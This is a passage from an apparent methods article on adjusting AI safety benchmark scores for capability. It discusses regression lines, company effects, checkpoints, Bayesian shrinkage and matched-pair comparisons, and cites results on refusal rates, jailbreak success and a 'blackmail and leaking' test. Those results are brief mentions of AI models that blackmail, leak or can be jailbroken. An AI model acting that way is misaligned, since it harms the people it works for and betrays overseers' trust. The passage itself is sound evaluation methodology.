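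One company can also strongly influence the result. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02 with every company included, but ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when Wang and colleagues left out one company at a time. In ELBench, the American models refused 40 to 50% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, while three of the four Chinese general-purpose models refused at least 94%. The gap was largest on content that is sensitive in Chinese schools. Since the two most capable models were American, some of the negative slope probably reflects the developers' country.

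A single line may not fit any of the companies well. On the blackmail and leaking test, capability and safety correlated at +0.59 among OpenAI's eight models and +0.71 among Anthropic's five, but at −0.90 among Qwen's five and −1.00 among Mistral's four. These figures are very noisy, since four models in random order would be perfectly reversed one time in 24, but they are still a reason to check whether the line changes when one company is left out.

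### Adding older and open-weight models

The most obvious remedy is to test more models. Older models and models with public weights are easy to find, and they widen the range of capability. In the Epoch example, adding the four earlier models to the four from 2026 reduced the line's standard error at GPT-6 Astra's score from 1.5 to 0.60 residual standard deviations.

Including older models could bias the line, because the relationship between capability and safety may be different for them. Suppose safety rises by half a point per index point up to a score of 150 and then stops rising. A line fitted only to models below 150 would predict 8 points too much safety for a model at 166. Adding more old models would make that prediction more precise, but the 8-point error would remain.

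Very weak models can also look safe because they fail to give a usable answer. Choi and colleagues tested 27 local models, built for particular languages, as well as the ten frontier models. Jailbreaks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a small French model, only 8% of the time. But 63% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and it scored 21.6% on a four-option knowledge test in French, below the 25% expected from guessing. Such a model would have high leverage because it is at the far end of the capability range, and it could tilt the whole line downwards. An evaluator should count irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals, and leave out models that can't do the test.

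Some tests also lack results for the models that would be most useful. When Wang and colleagues expanded their panel to about 40 models, they ran the new ones only on the safety tests that need no tools. Only 19 of the original 22 models had valid results on AgentHarm.

### Using training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A company could test dozens of these and see a wide range of capability within each model. This could be a good way to learn how safety changes during one training run, and outsiders can do it too if the developer publishes the checkpoints.

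Checkpoints from the same model add few independent points for fitting the capability line. With 20 checkpoints from each of three models, and a correlation of 0.9 between the residuals of checkpoints from one model, 60 test results determine the line's height about as well as 3.3 unrelated models would. The slope might be much more precise, but it would describe how safety changed with capability while those three models were trained, which may differ from how safety varies with capability between finished models. Developers often do most of their safety training late, so an early checkpoint may be unsafe because that training hasn't happened yet. Fitting the line would then count the effect of safety training as an effect of capability and remove it from the residual, which is supposed to measure it.

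### Separating company from capability

An evaluator can add a term for each company to the regression, much as the typical value-added model has a term for each teacher. The slope then depends only on comparisons between models from the same company. This reduces the over-correction that Koedel and colleagues warned about, because less of the effect of the companies' safety work is attributed to capability.

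The evaluator has to keep the company's effect in the final score. If she subtracts it along with the effect of capability, the residual shows only whether a model is safer than others from the same company, so a company that made all its models safer would get no credit.

Adding company terms also makes the slope less precise. If only a quarter of the variance in capability lies within companies, the slope's standard error doubles. If the company terms also explain a third of the residual variance, the standard error rises by a factor of about 1.6 instead. With 15 models from six companies, the regression estimates seven numbers from 15 points. A company with only one model in the panel contributes nothing to the slope.

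A compromise is to treat the company effects as random draws from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for companies with few models towards the average. An evaluator who keeps the same line can still get more accurate intervals by resampling whole companies, as Wang and colleagues did for some of their results.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of what the evaluator thought likely beforehand. Suppose a small panel gives a slope of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, while earlier tests suggest a slope of 0.4, give or take 0.2. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives:

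(0.9/0.16 + 0.4/0.04) / (1/0.16 + 1/0.04) = 0.50

The standard error falls to 0.18. This is a sensible way to avoid an extreme slope, but the prior gets 80% of the weight. Another evaluator who expected a slope of 0.2 would get 0.34. For a model 20 points above the average capability, the two evaluators would disagree about the residual by more than 3 points, and adding test items would hardly reduce the gap. The studies above differ in sign, so people could reasonably hold different priors. Publishing the residuals under several priors would at least show which results depend on the choice of prior.

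Evaluators can also shrink the residuals themselves. Residuals at the end of the line are less certain and should shrink by a larger proportion, whereas the scores of teachers with equal amounts of data all shrink by the same proportion. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, the best estimate for the new frontier model is about 0.73 times its residual, compared with 0.93 for a model of average capability. A residual of +6 at the frontier then becomes +4.4, and a residual of +5 in the middle becomes +4.7, so the two models swap ranks. This fairly reflects the evidence, but a new model that really is exceptionally safe would get less credit for it.

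### Comparing similar models without a line

If two models are almost equally capable, an evaluator can compare their safety scores directly. Error in the capability line affects both predictions in almost the same way, so it nearly cancels. In ELBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by only 1.5 points in capability and by 8.3 points in safety. Leaving out the InnoSpark models changed their residuals by 3 to 5 points, but Claude's lead in the residuals only shrank from 7.9 points to 6.2.

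Some safety gaps between models of similar capability are too large for any plausible slope of the capability line to explain. Choi and colleagues found that the Korean model A.X-K1 scored 82.4% on a Korean-language knowledge test and GPT-5.4 scored 84.6%, but Korean-language jailbreaks succeeded 90.0% of the time against A.X-K1 and 45.3% against GPT-5.4. On Wang and colleagues' blackmail and leaking test, three models with similar capability scored 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek V3) for safety, where 1 is safest.

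Fresh items also help most in this kind of comparison, because the number of models no longer limits the precision, although wording, graders and item families still do.

Comparing models in matched pairs means giving up a single ranking of all models, and it matters which models are paired. Two models with the same score on a knowledge test may differ in their skill with tools, and a company could choose a rival that makes its own model look good. An evaluator can guard against this by fixing the matching rule in advance, for example by comparing every pair within two index points. If the most capable model then has no match, the evaluator can report that model's safety score next to that of the closest model below it, with the difference in capability, and leave out the residual.
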